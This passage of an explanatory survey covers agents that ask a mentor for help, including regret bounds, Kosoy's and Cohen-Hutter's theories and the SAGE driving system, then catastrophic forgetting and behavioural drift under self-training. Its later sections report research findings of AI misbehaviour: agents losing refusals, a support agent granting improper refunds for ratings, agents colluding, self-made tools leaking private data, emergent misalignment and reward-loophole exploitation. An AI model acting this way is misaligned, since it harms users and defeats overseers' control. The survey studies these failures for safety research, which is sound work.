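Without further assumptions about the mentor, an agent cannot both ask for help rarely and reliably avoid catastrophe. If the share of situations in which it asks goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1, which means that in the worst case it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This is true even if the agent knows in advance every situation it will meet.

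The proof describes each situation by a number between 0 and 1, such as the cart's load as a share of its maximum, and allows two actions, such as braking early and braking late. It divides the range into equal sections and picks the right action for each section separately, so an answer about one section gives no information about the others. The right action always has a payoff of 1. The wrong action has the same payoff at the edges of a section, but its payoff falls toward the middle as steeply as a slope limit allows.

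Take a million steps, 10,000 sections and a slope limit of 1. A wrong action then carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections have no answer. It has to guess there and is wrong about half the time, which makes about 450,000 wrong actions. Its chance of surviving them all is

$$\Big(1-\tfrac{1}{40{,}000}\Big)^{450{,}000}\approx e^{-11.25}\approx 0.000013,$$

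or about 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections has to be well above the number of questions, or the agent could ask once in each section. It also has to be well below the number of steps. With a million sections, the dips would be so shallow that even an agent that was wrong every time would have at least a 61% chance of surviving. If the share of questions goes to zero, some number of sections always meets both conditions.

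### When to ask

The proof relies on a mentor whose policy can switch back and forth without any pattern. A real supervisor usually follows simpler rules, such as braking early above a certain load. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. Their algorithm starts with equal weights on a finite list of candidate policies that approximates this class.

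On each step, the agent asks the mentor with a fixed probability, however familiar the situation. It then lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently from the mentor. On the other steps, it picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Before carrying out that candidate's action, it searches its stored answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor.

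The search has to look for the nearest case in which the mentor took the action the candidate proposes. Suppose a candidate proposes braking late with a load of 80 kilograms, and the mentor has braked early at 79 kilograms and late at 30. The nearest case is only 1 kilogram away, but the mentor braked early in it. The nearest case in which the mentor braked late is 50 kilograms away, so the cart should ask for help.

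The vote keeps the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the harm each one can do. The agent acts alone only if the mentor chose the same action in a similar situation, so a wrong choice should be only slightly worse than the right one.

### How many questions

The rates depend on *n*, the number of dimensions, which is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Over *T* steps,

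$$\text{regret}\sim T^{-1/(2n+1)},\qquad \text{share of steps with a question}\sim T^{-1/(4n+2)}.$$

In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues strike a different balance between the two, and both quantities scale as *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2). For a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, the rates are:

| Numbers describing a situation | Regret, 2024 | Questions, 2024 | Regret, 2025 | Questions, 2025 |
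|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 37% | 0.18 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 0.53 | 53% |

These figures show how the problem grows but don't predict an accident rate, because the missing constants can be large and the 2025 paper measures regret slightly differently. At 500 stops a day, the cart would take about five and a half years to make a million stops. At the 2024 rates, the cart would ask 50 questions a day in one dimension and 360 a day in ten. Reducing regret to 0.01 in ten dimensions would take 10⁴² steps.

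The cause is the number of answers needed to cover all the possibilities. On a line of length 1, five well-placed answers put every point within 0.1 of one of them. If a situation is described by ten numbers between 0 and 1, getting within 0.1 on every number takes 5¹⁰ answers, or nearly 10 million. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers, so the method would need a short description of what matters in the image.

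In one dimension, too, the 2024 algorithm asks only a minority of its questions because the situation is unfamiliar. The same rough calculation gives about 10,000 of these questions, compared with about 100,000 asked at random to train its vote.

### When two situations are similar

The distance check depends on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If the mentor would take some action in situation *x*′, copying it in a similar situation *x* costs little:

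$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

*L* is again a slope limit, but unlike the methods that expand a safe set, this algorithm doesn't require the value of *L*. It also doesn't require situations to be represented as lists of numbers, as long as there is a way to measure how far the current situation is from those whose answers are stored.

Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 millimetres wide and the other 3.1, which usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 millimetres, describing spots only by size would break the assumption, but a better description would place the two spots far apart. They also prove that some such assumption is necessary. Without one, a single departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, and no algorithm that rarely asks for help can avoid every such departure, even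 if the mentor's policy comes from a simple class.

The assumption is hard to guarantee because the algorithm needs perfect measurements of distance, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs remains a major open problem. If the sealant is clear, the measured distance stays close to zero, so the cart copies old answers about rough concrete instead of asking for help.

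The mentor's policy must also stay fixed. If the supervisor starts recommending earlier braking because the floor has changed, but the cart's description of the situation doesn't reflect that change, the stored answers contradict the new ones.

### From safety to reward

The 2024 guarantee covers only catastrophes. The 2025 paper extends it to reward in a world with infinitely many states, where some errors are permanent and the agent is never reset. Regret here is the gap between the agent's total reward and what the mentor would have earned by starting from the same place and following its own path. If the cart drives off the loading dock, its regret includes the reward for every parcel the mentor would have delivered afterward.

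The proof splits the lost reward into the loss from reaching worse situations than the mentor would have and the loss from acting worse than the mentor would in those situations. Both losses stay small if copying the mentor's action from a similar situation leads to similar results. The total lost reward is then at most *T* + 1 times the safety regret. Since the safety regret goes to zero, the average loss per step does too.

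The agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and the safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore use the chance of moving into any chosen set of states as the payoff, instead of "avoiding catastrophe", without changing the algorithm.

The agent is guaranteed only to do about as well as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because building the list of candidate policies takes too much computation. They suggest starting with recorded data, so that the mentor doesn't have to cover every kind of situation from scratch. For the cart, the data could be a year of a human driver's stops.

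### Asking until the doubts are gone

Two earlier approaches use probabilities instead of distances. Each starts with a set of hypotheses about the world and updates their probabilities as evidence arrives.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent that can hand any decision to an advisor. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses, each covering both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It picks one at random according to its probability and follows the best policy for it. The agent takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, the advisor decides.

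Suppose the cart considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, the floor has good grip, and the advisor drives at full speed at least 20% of the time. Under the second, the floor is slippery, and the advisor never drives at full speed. Before driving at full speed for the first time, the cart hands control to the advisor. If the advisor drives at full speed, that rules out the second hypothesis, and the cart can do the same from then on. If the advisor slows down 20 times in a row, the probability of the first hypothesis falls to about 1% or less, because 0.8²⁰ is 0.012. The cart discards a hypothesis once it becomes unlikely enough.

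The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must have at least some minimum chance of taking the best long-term action. It can otherwise be mediocre, because the agent works out which of the permitted actions is best. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm has no comparable way to outperform its mentor.

A horizon of about a million steps contributes a factor of roughly 0.03 to Kosoy's bound on average regret and 30 to the bound on the number of handovers. Both bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5, so having 100 hypotheses multiplies them by 1,000. The regret bound is then about 30, which is uninformative because average regret cannot exceed 1. The analysis also requires finite numbers of states and actions.

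### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an agent to consider infinitely many models of the world, as long as one of them is true. The agent ranks the models by probability and keeps the most likely ones until together they cover a fraction β of the total probability, say 95%. It then chooses the policy whose worst result across those models is best.

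An agent this cautious would try very little, so it needs a mentor to show it what else is possible. At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. The mentor acts if its calculated result beats the agent's own worst-case result by more than a random margin, or if every option has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

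Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For a given event *E*, such as a cart tipping over, the probability that the agent is never the first to cause it is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

where *w* is the initial probability of the true model and *c* is the relative weight of a particular copy of it. The copy matches the true model exactly until *E* happens, and then gives zero reward forever. Before *E*, the two make the same predictions, so no evidence can separate them. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models that the agent considers, and causing *E* looks worthless in the worst case. The agent then does something else or lets the mentor decide.

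The designers don't have to define the event, or even think of it, which is a clear advantage over a safety filter. But the agent must be extremely cautious. If the true model starts with a probability of 10% and the copy with 0.1%, the agent needs a β of 99.999% to keep the risk below 1%. The mentor can reduce the caution needed by acting alone at first, which raises the probability of the true model.

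The same reasoning makes the agent avoid harmless novelties, such as entering an aisle for the first time, until the mentor does them first. The agent can still learn to outperform the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which earns twice as much reward as the other. In the long run, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

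The agent is an ideal that no computer could run in general, and Cohen and Hutter give no bounds for any finite number of steps. The theories compare as follows:

| Theory | The agent asks when | What the guarantee needs from the mentor | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | no similar stored answer supports the action | a fixed policy from a known, learnable class | the number of questions in high dimensions |
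| Kosoy | a surviving hypothesis rules out the advisor taking the action | no fatal actions, and sometimes the best one | only finitely many states, actions and hypotheses |
| Cohen and Hutter | the mentor might do much better than the worst case | a policy that the agent considers possible | computation, and no bounds for finite time |

### Fear and curiosity in a self-driving system

SAGE is a driving system that decides when to hand over control and learns from what happens next. Hu, Huang and colleagues built it around two numbers, which they call fear and curiosity (*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

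An ensemble of models predicts the next state and the probability of a safety violation, such as a collision. Fear combines that probability, *ĉ*, with a measure of the models' uncertainty, σ̂:

$$F_t=b\,\hat c_t+(1-b)\,\hat\sigma_t$$

The weight *b* is between 0 and 1. SAGE also simulates a few steps ahead and computes fear along the predicted path, so it can respond to dangers that take time to develop.

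Curiosity is the size of the latest prediction error. In other systems, curiosity is a reward that draws the learner towards surprises. In SAGE it lowers the level of fear at which the expert takes over:

$$\tau_t=\tau_{\max}-\rho(C_t)\,(\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min})$$

Here τ is the threshold and ρ rescales curiosity, *C*, using a running average of recent values. Suppose the cart predicts a 20% chance of a collision and has an uncertainty of 0.4. Weighting the two equally gives a fear of 0.3. If the threshold can vary between 0.2 and 0.6, and rescaled curiosity is 0.25, the threshold is 0.5. Fear is below the threshold, so the cart carries on. After several bad predictions, rescaled curiosity might rise to 0.9. The threshold then falls to 0.24, which is below the cart's fear, so the expert takes over.

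The expert keeps control for a short time, so that it doesn't swap back and forth with the system on every frame. SAGE then trains its policy to imitate the expert, with a weight that depends on how much better it estimates the expert's action to be than its own:

$$\omega=\exp\big(Q(s,a^{\text{expert}})-Q(s,a^{\text{own}})\big)$$

*Q* is the estimated long-term value of an action. If the expert's action scores 1 point higher than SAGE's own, the weight is about 2.7, and if it scores 1 point lower, the weight is about 0.37. This protects SAGE from copying a poor expert, but only if the estimates are right. If SAGE overrates its own mistaken action, it gives the expert's correction too little weight.

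The policy also learns to keep its average fear below a target. During training, SAGE treats any actual violation as the end of the run, with a penalty large enough to outweigh all the reward the policy could have earned.

#### Results

Hu and colleagues took 500 traffic scenarios recorded by the self-driving company Waymo and used 400 for training and 100 for testing. In the adversarial versions, they changed the behaviour of nearby vehicles to make dangerous moves more likely, such as cutting in front of the car. The results on the test scenarios, without an expert to take over, are averages over five training runs:

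| Method | Collisions, normal traffic | Collisions, adversarial traffic | Success, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, a standard learner | 21.2% | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| TD3, another standard learner | 20.6% | 46.6% | 44.0% |
| FNI-RL, which predicts danger but has no expert | 12.4% | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% | 79.6% |

SAGE averaged 7.9 metres per second in adversarial traffic, compared with 8.4 for the standard learner, so it didn't avoid collisions simply by driving slowly.

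None of the three methods compared with SAGE had an expert during training, so the table shows the combined benefit of having an expert and calling it at the right moments. Without an expert, FNI-RL still reduced collisions relative to SAC by about half as much as SAGE did. Hu and colleagues could have isolated the value of good timing by giving another learner the same amount of expert help at random times.

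Tests of SAGE on a small wheeled robot offer a fairer comparison, because two of the rival methods also learned from human guidance. The robot had to pass through gaps and around obstacles, some of them moving, in 20 trials of each of four tasks. SAGE succeeded in all 80 trials, while those two methods succeeded in 70 and 67. In one task, the expert stopped abruptly whenever another vehicle cut across. Over nine rounds of practice and retraining, SAGE learned to steer behind the vehicle instead. But the robot moved at less than half a metre per second, so these tests don't show whether a handover would come soon enough at road speeds.

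#### The wrong kind of uncertainty

Hu and colleagues describe the uncertainty in their fear signal as epistemic, the kind that more data would reduce. Their formula averages the noise that each model predicts for itself:

$$\hat\sigma_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i$$

σ̂ is the aleatoric part of the ensemble's variance and leaves out the disagreement between the models' predictions. When the cart's five models predict braking distances from 1.0 to 2.6 metres, each with a noise of 0.1 metres, σ̂ is only 0.1. If they all predict 1.8 metres with a noise of 0.57, σ̂ is 0.57. The cart is therefore more likely to call the expert when braking distances are random, which no lesson can change, than when it faces a speed it has never tried.

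Predicted noise may still rise in unfamiliar places, which could explain why SAGE works as well as it does, but the training does not ensure that it rises. Adding the spread of the predictions to the formula would be a simple fix. Curiosity partly compensates, but prediction error can be measured only after the event, so the cart would still have its high threshold from the rough concrete when it first stopped on the sealed floor.

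#### An expert who already knew the way

Another experiment tested how SAGE adapts to change. A simulated car drove one long route for 1,000 training episodes, then a different route for 500, with added vehicles such as buses and fire engines. After the switch, two other learners had clearly more collisions and red-light violations. SAGE's performance fell much less and recovered faster. Its fear and the number of takeovers rose at first and then declined.

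However, the expert on the second route was a policy that Hu and colleagues had already trained on that route. The experiment therefore shows that SAGE can notice the change and learn from a helper who is ready for it, but not what happens when the route is also new to the helper, as is likely when nobody expected the change.

Hu and colleagues add that fear may be miscalibrated when sensors degrade or a scene is highly unusual, so help could come too late or when it isn't needed. They present SAGE as a way to reduce risk and don't claim it guarantees safety.

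### Robots that learn from corrections

A system can also learn from human help without deciding when to ask for it. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trains its robots on demonstrations, the robots' own attempts and corrections from people. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called RECAP, and a vision-language-action model trained with it.

In each round, the robot attempts a task, and the attempt is labeled a success or failure. An operator may take over by remote control to correct a mistake. A second network then learns to predict how many more steps the robot will need to finish, and training uses changes in this prediction to judge each action. If the prediction drops from about 100 steps to 80 after the robot takes ten steps, the robot is ten steps further ahead than expected.

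This gain is called the advantage. RECAP turns it into a simple label for whether an action improved matters, and trains the model on both good and bad actions with the label as an extra input. In use, the model can then produce the kind of action labelled "improved". Amin and colleagues chose this approach because common alternatives discard or give less weight to much of the data from poor attempts, which also contains information.

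They report that RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The robots made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory. These are the company's own results, and the model had already been pre-trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

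With RECAP, a person decides when to step in, so the robot doesn't need to recognize its own limits. But the person has to watch the robot and notice the mistake in time. That works for folding laundry, where an error usually wastes a few minutes, but less well for a cart that needs two thirds of a metre to stop.

### Slow, inattentive and mistaken mentors

The theories assume that the mentor answers within the same step. Suppose the supervisor needs three seconds to look at a screen and reply. At 2 metres per second, the cart travels 6 metres in that time and then needs another 0.68 metres to stop. It must either recognize the unfamiliar situation almost 7 metres ahead or slow down while it waits. Slowing down to wait is a reasonable default in an empty aisle but could be dangerous for a car in fast traffic.

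The number of questions also matters. If two hundred carts each ask 50 a day, one supervisor on a ten-hour shift has 3.6 seconds to answer each question. Designers can reduce the load by raising the threshold for asking, but this leaves more decisions to carts that may be wrong. They also have to make sure that asking doesn't become a way to avoid bad scores, as it did for Cursor's coding agent.

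Asking less often may make the mentor's help worse. All three theories aim for a rate of questions that falls towards zero, and assume that the mentor answers the ten-thousandth question as well as the first. But a supervisor whom the cart asks for help once a month may be busy with something else, and will have had little recent practice. Hu and colleagues' simulated tests don't measure this effect, because their experts were trained policies, which don't get distracted.

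A mistaken mentor weakens the guarantees because Plaut and colleagues' bound is relative to the mentor. Even an agent with no regret is only as safe as the person it copies, and a very small risk in each of the mentor's decisions adds up for both the mentor and the agent. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. The algorithm can also spread a mentor's mistake to similar situations. If the supervisor once approves late braking with a heavy load, the cart can use that answer as grounds for braking late with every similar load.

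In Kosoy's algorithm, a single mistake by the advisor could do more damage. Suppose the floor is slippery and the advisor accidentally drives at full speed. Under the hypothesis that the floor is slippery, that action had zero probability, so the agent permanently discards the hypothesis even though it is true. Every remaining hypothesis allows full speed, so the cart can choose it without asking. Kosoy's proof excludes this case by assuming that the advisor never takes a fatal action. An engineer could instead give such mistakes a small probability, but then the test for which actions are safe would need a cutoff above zero.

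The mentor's task also matters. Cohen and Hutter note that people may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves because it is too complicated. A supervisor who drives the cart will probably stick to manoeuvres they understand, while one who has to approve the cart's own plan must judge something they might never have thought of. The agents in all three theories therefore ask the mentor to choose the action. Many coding agents instead ask a person to approve a finished change, which is quicker for both sides but relies on the reviewer to spot any problems.

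## How repeated self-training changes a system's behaviour

Once the cart has learned, from a mentor or from its own test stops, that it needs 68 centimetres to stop on the sealed floor, training has to update its model to match. That training can make the cart brake worse on concrete, even if every new measurement is correct and the model has an input for surface type.

### How one fix causes another fault

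Suppose the cart's model has an input *s*, which is 1 on the sealed floor and 0 on concrete. It predicts the stopping distance from 2 metres per second, in centimetres, as

$$\hat d=a+b\,s$$

The model predicts a stopping distance of *a* centimetres on concrete and *a* + *b* on the sealed floor. Before the floor changes, *a* is 34 and *b* is 0. Setting both to 34 would make the model right on both floors. But if the cart trains only on sealed-floor stops, *a* and *b* affect the prediction equally, so ordinary training raises each by 17. The model then correctly predicts 68 centimetres on the sealed floor but predicts 51 on concrete, where the cart brakes 17 centimetres too early. If the cart then trains only on concrete stops, *a* falls back to 34 and *b* stays at 17. The sealed-floor prediction drops to 51, and the cart brakes 17 centimetres too late for a worker there.

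In this tiny model, each further pair of corrections halves the error. A neural network may have billions of weights, most of which affect many behaviours, so correcting one behaviour can worsen others, and errors may not shrink as steadily. Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting.

The cart's behaviour also affects what it trains on next. If its route planner avoids aisles where the model predicts long stops, the cart records fewer stops there, so the next training set covers those aisles even less.

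### Replaying old data

The most common remedy is replay, which mixes old data into the new. If the cart's training set includes some concrete stops, only *a* = 34 and *b* = 34 fits everything. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much old text a language model needs. In 1,500 runs, they took models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and trained them further on one of twelve kinds of text. The following formula closely predicted each model's final error on its original text:

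$$L=L_0+A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}}+E$$

Here *L*₀ is the error before the new training, *D* is the amount of new text, *N* is the number of parameters and *p* is the share of old text in the mix. The other letters are constants fitted for each kind of text.

Their rule of thumb is that 1% of old text is enough. By their constants, 1% divides the forgetting term by about 2 for Wikipedia articles, 4 for scientific papers and 28 for mathematics exercises, so 1% doesn't always remove the problem. Smaller models forgot more. But *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites an earlier study in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters, so engineers shouldn't assume that a large model is safe from forgetting.

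Replayed data can also go out of date, as the stored concrete stops would if the owners sealed the rest of the building.

### Penalizing changes to important weights

Engineers who no longer have the old data can instead penalize changes to the weights that mattered for it. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, adds a penalty to the error on the new data:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k F_k\,\big(\theta_k-\theta_k^{\text{old}}\big)^2$$

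*F*ₖ measures how strongly the old predictions depend on weight *k*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The cart's predictions on concrete depend on *a* but not *b*, so the penalty holds *a* at 34 and training raises *b* to 34. A penalty applied equally to both weights would still spread the change across them and spoil the braking on concrete.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that the size of the weight changes did not consistently predict forgetting. A better predictor was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model π₀:

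$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

This quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition test and 71% in language models. Measuring it requires no old data, so a deployed system could track it during every update. Shenfeld and colleagues see elastic weight consolidation as a rough way of keeping it small.

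### Training on the model's own answers

An image test by Shenfeld and colleagues shows why the training method matters. A network had to report whether a digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Supervised training, which imitates given answers, pushed the network towards the particular digits used as labels. Reinforcement learning let it keep the correct answers it was already likely to give, so it changed less and forgot less. When the researchers chose the labels that required the smallest change, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The pattern also appeared when they trained a simulated robot to pick up a can and then tested it on opening and closing drawers.

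Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, measured the difference on language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The supervised examples were correct answers from a larger model. The reinforcement-learning method, GRPO, is on-policy, meaning that it trains on answers the current model has just produced. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

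| Trained on | Supervised: gain on this task | Supervised: average loss on others | GRPO: gain on this task | GRPO: average loss on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss is a slight improvement. Chen and colleagues then varied the method to find the cause. Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in most cases. Supervised training on correct answers that the model had written before training began still caused severe forgetting, but regenerating the answers at the start of each pass through the data nearly or completely prevented it. Fresh data therefore seem to matter most, which supports Cursor's decision to keep its retraining cycle short.

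Reinforcement learning does not always cause less forgetting than supervised training. It caused slightly more in a simple simulation where the starting policy had only one typical response. Chen and colleagues also report that forgetting did not always correlate with the measure proposed in *RL's Razor*.

### Safety before and after self-training

A model can keep its general abilities and still become less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested several models before and after they trained on tasks or data they had generated. These included Absolute Zero models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, a 70-billion-parameter planning agent and a 7-billion-parameter agent that operates a computer.

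Every model that trained on data it had generated became less safe on the standard tests. Safety declined gradually in a 200-step repeat of the Absolute Zero training, with tests every ten steps. The computer agent stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

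Absolute Zero trains models on answers they have just generated, yet their safety still declined, so on-policy training evidently doesn't protect safety by itself. The models are rewarded for solving tasks but never for refusing them. Some also started without the usual safety training, so part of their decline in safety may come from a greater ability to carry out harmful requests.

### Drift when the weights stay fixed

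An agent's behaviour can change without retraining, because the notes and tools it saves affect its later work. Shao and colleagues had an agent built on a 480-billion-parameter coding model work through three rounds of software repairs and write down strategies. With these strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling it to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%. A test with equally long but irrelevant notes would help show how much of the decline came from the strategies themselves.

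An agent that learns from its memory of past interactions can change suddenly. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to link refunds with good ratings, and its safety had fallen sharply.

To test tool reuse, the team gave agents built on eight models 25 pairs of tasks. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack an ordinary archive, then reuse it on one designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. About half of these failures came from a flaw in the tool and about half from how the agent used it. The main results don't include the same agents doing the second task without a saved tool, so they can't show how much of the danger came from reuse.

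#### Habits learned from easy problems

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied drift caused by the record of past rewards in an agent's prompt. Their agents could solve a mathematics problem directly, with a penalty of 0.2, or use a coding tool, with a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or about 42 on an easy one.

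The agents saw up to five easy problems before they attempted hard ones. DPO and GRPO in the table are two methods that Han and colleagues used to train a 4-billion-parameter model to use the tool:

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before → after five easy ones | Accuracy on hard problems, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
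| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

Skipping the tool makes sense on easy problems, but the agents carried the habit over to hard ones. Accuracy fluctuated between rounds, so the steady fall in tool use is better evidence than accuracy differences of a few points. Because the weights never changed, clearing the history would restore the original behaviour.

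#### Imitation among agents

Han and colleagues also let eight agents, each an 8-billion-parameter model, decide in every round whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%; otherwise it shrank by 20%. The other agents' capital stayed the same. All the agents saw every agent's choice and the outcome.

When collusion needed only four of the eight agents to succeed, its rate started at 76.8% without special training, 57.1% after DPO training against it and 35.7% after GRPO. The rate then rose as the agents saw collusion succeed. When success required six or all eight agents, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often to almost nothing. The agents were responding to the payoffs. In the published example, they describe the choice as whether to share information, which doesn't sound like wrongdoing.

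Han and colleagues conclude that alignment training offers limited protection against this kind of drift, though another of their experiments gave a more favourable result. Two groups of agents bargained over a number for six rounds, one trying to raise it and the other to lower it. Agents trained with DPO to keep to their roles seldom broke them in any round, while untrained agents broke theirs more often as the rounds went on.

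### Tracing a failure to its cause

In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) criticize *Your Agent May Misevolve* for reporting an overall decline in safety without showing that the agent's changes to itself caused particular failures. They add that its tests cover too short a period to capture the long-term effects of a change.

One benchmark simulates a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, the agent first does five tasks, during which it may rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools. It then takes five safety tests with self-modification switched off, and a copy that has never modified itself takes the same tests. The researchers ran the benchmark with Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, for 720 tests in all.

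The changed agents completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the twins, but they also failed 316 safety tests, while the twins failed none. Changes to tools led to the most failures, at 55.8%, compared with 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory. One tool made by an agent hid private details only when the agent instructed it to.

The twins have a perfect record because Das and colleagues kept only tests that the twins passed. They rewrote each test up to five times in search of a version that the changed agent would fail. Across all 3,435 versions, the changed agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the twins 833 times (24%). Only the changed agent failed in 514 cases, and only the twin failed in 242. If self-modification made no difference, these two numbers should be about equal, so chance could account for nearly half of the 514. The remaining excess is good evidence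 that self-modification caused harm, although the search for tests that the changed agents would fail probably inflates it.

The pairing therefore improves on a simple before-and-after comparison, but it answers the criticism only for self-modification as a whole. To link an individual failure to a particular change, the team had a language model judge whether the explanation was convincing. The judge, Kimi K2.5, was also one of the three models under test. Das and colleagues acknowledge that tracing a failure to one saved tool or memory would require a twin that differs only in that item. Each test would also need many repeats, because agents behave differently from run to run.

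### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Training on one narrow fault can also cause misbehaviour in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and others trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models then gave harmful answers to questions that weren't about code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the same effect in a 70-billion-parameter model, where training on risky financial material raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

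According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the broad misbehaviour caused by training on insecure code largely disappears if the same code is presented as material for a security course. The paper attributes the misbehaviour to a pattern of internal activity, a kind of persona, that is present in the model before the harmful training. Blocking this pattern throughout training cut broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model without the harmful training produced misbehaviour in up to 45.4% of answers. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects made the effect stronger, so faulty examples from every part of a product could do more damage than the same number from one part.

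Narrow training harms a model's answers to some test questions more than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict which questions the model would go wrong on from its internal activity before the training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but notes that the measured rates depend on the choice of judge and threshold and can partly reflect a general loss of ability. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

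In all these experiments, researchers chose the harmful data on purpose. Self-training could produce such data by accident, as when a loophole in the reward taught Cursor's coding agent to make invalid tool calls. The experiments don't show how often such accidents would lead to wider misbehaviour.

### From test scenarios to products

The small size of some test models is not the main obstacle to applying these results to products. The forgetting experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues leave larger models to future work. But drift through memory appeared in a model with 480 billion parameters, and one of the SEABench models has a trillion parameters.

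The scenarios are a bigger problem because researchers wrote some of the memories by hand, fixed the payoffs for collusion and searched for tests that agents would fail. The experiments show that an agent can drift in these ways without an attacker, but the 316 failures in 720 tests are a poor guide to how often a product would fail. A product might fail less often because a company's engineers can mix in safety data and catch some changes with tests before release. But it may also handle millions of tasks between resets, compared with ten in a SEABench sequence, so even rare failures would turn up.

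A company could measure its own rate by running an unchanged copy alongside the self-updating product, in a sandbox, on a random sample of real tasks. This would keep the unchanged copy, which is the useful part of SEABench's design, and avoid the selection of tests.

### Controllers that slow or reverse learning

Another approach is to supervise the learning process as it runs. In *AI Training Manager* (2026), Rao and Advani use a language model, GPT-5.4, to read measurements from a training run and adjust settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Every setting has an allowed range and a maximum change per decision, and a simple program rejects any adjustment outside these limits. The manager can also restore an earlier saved version of the system.

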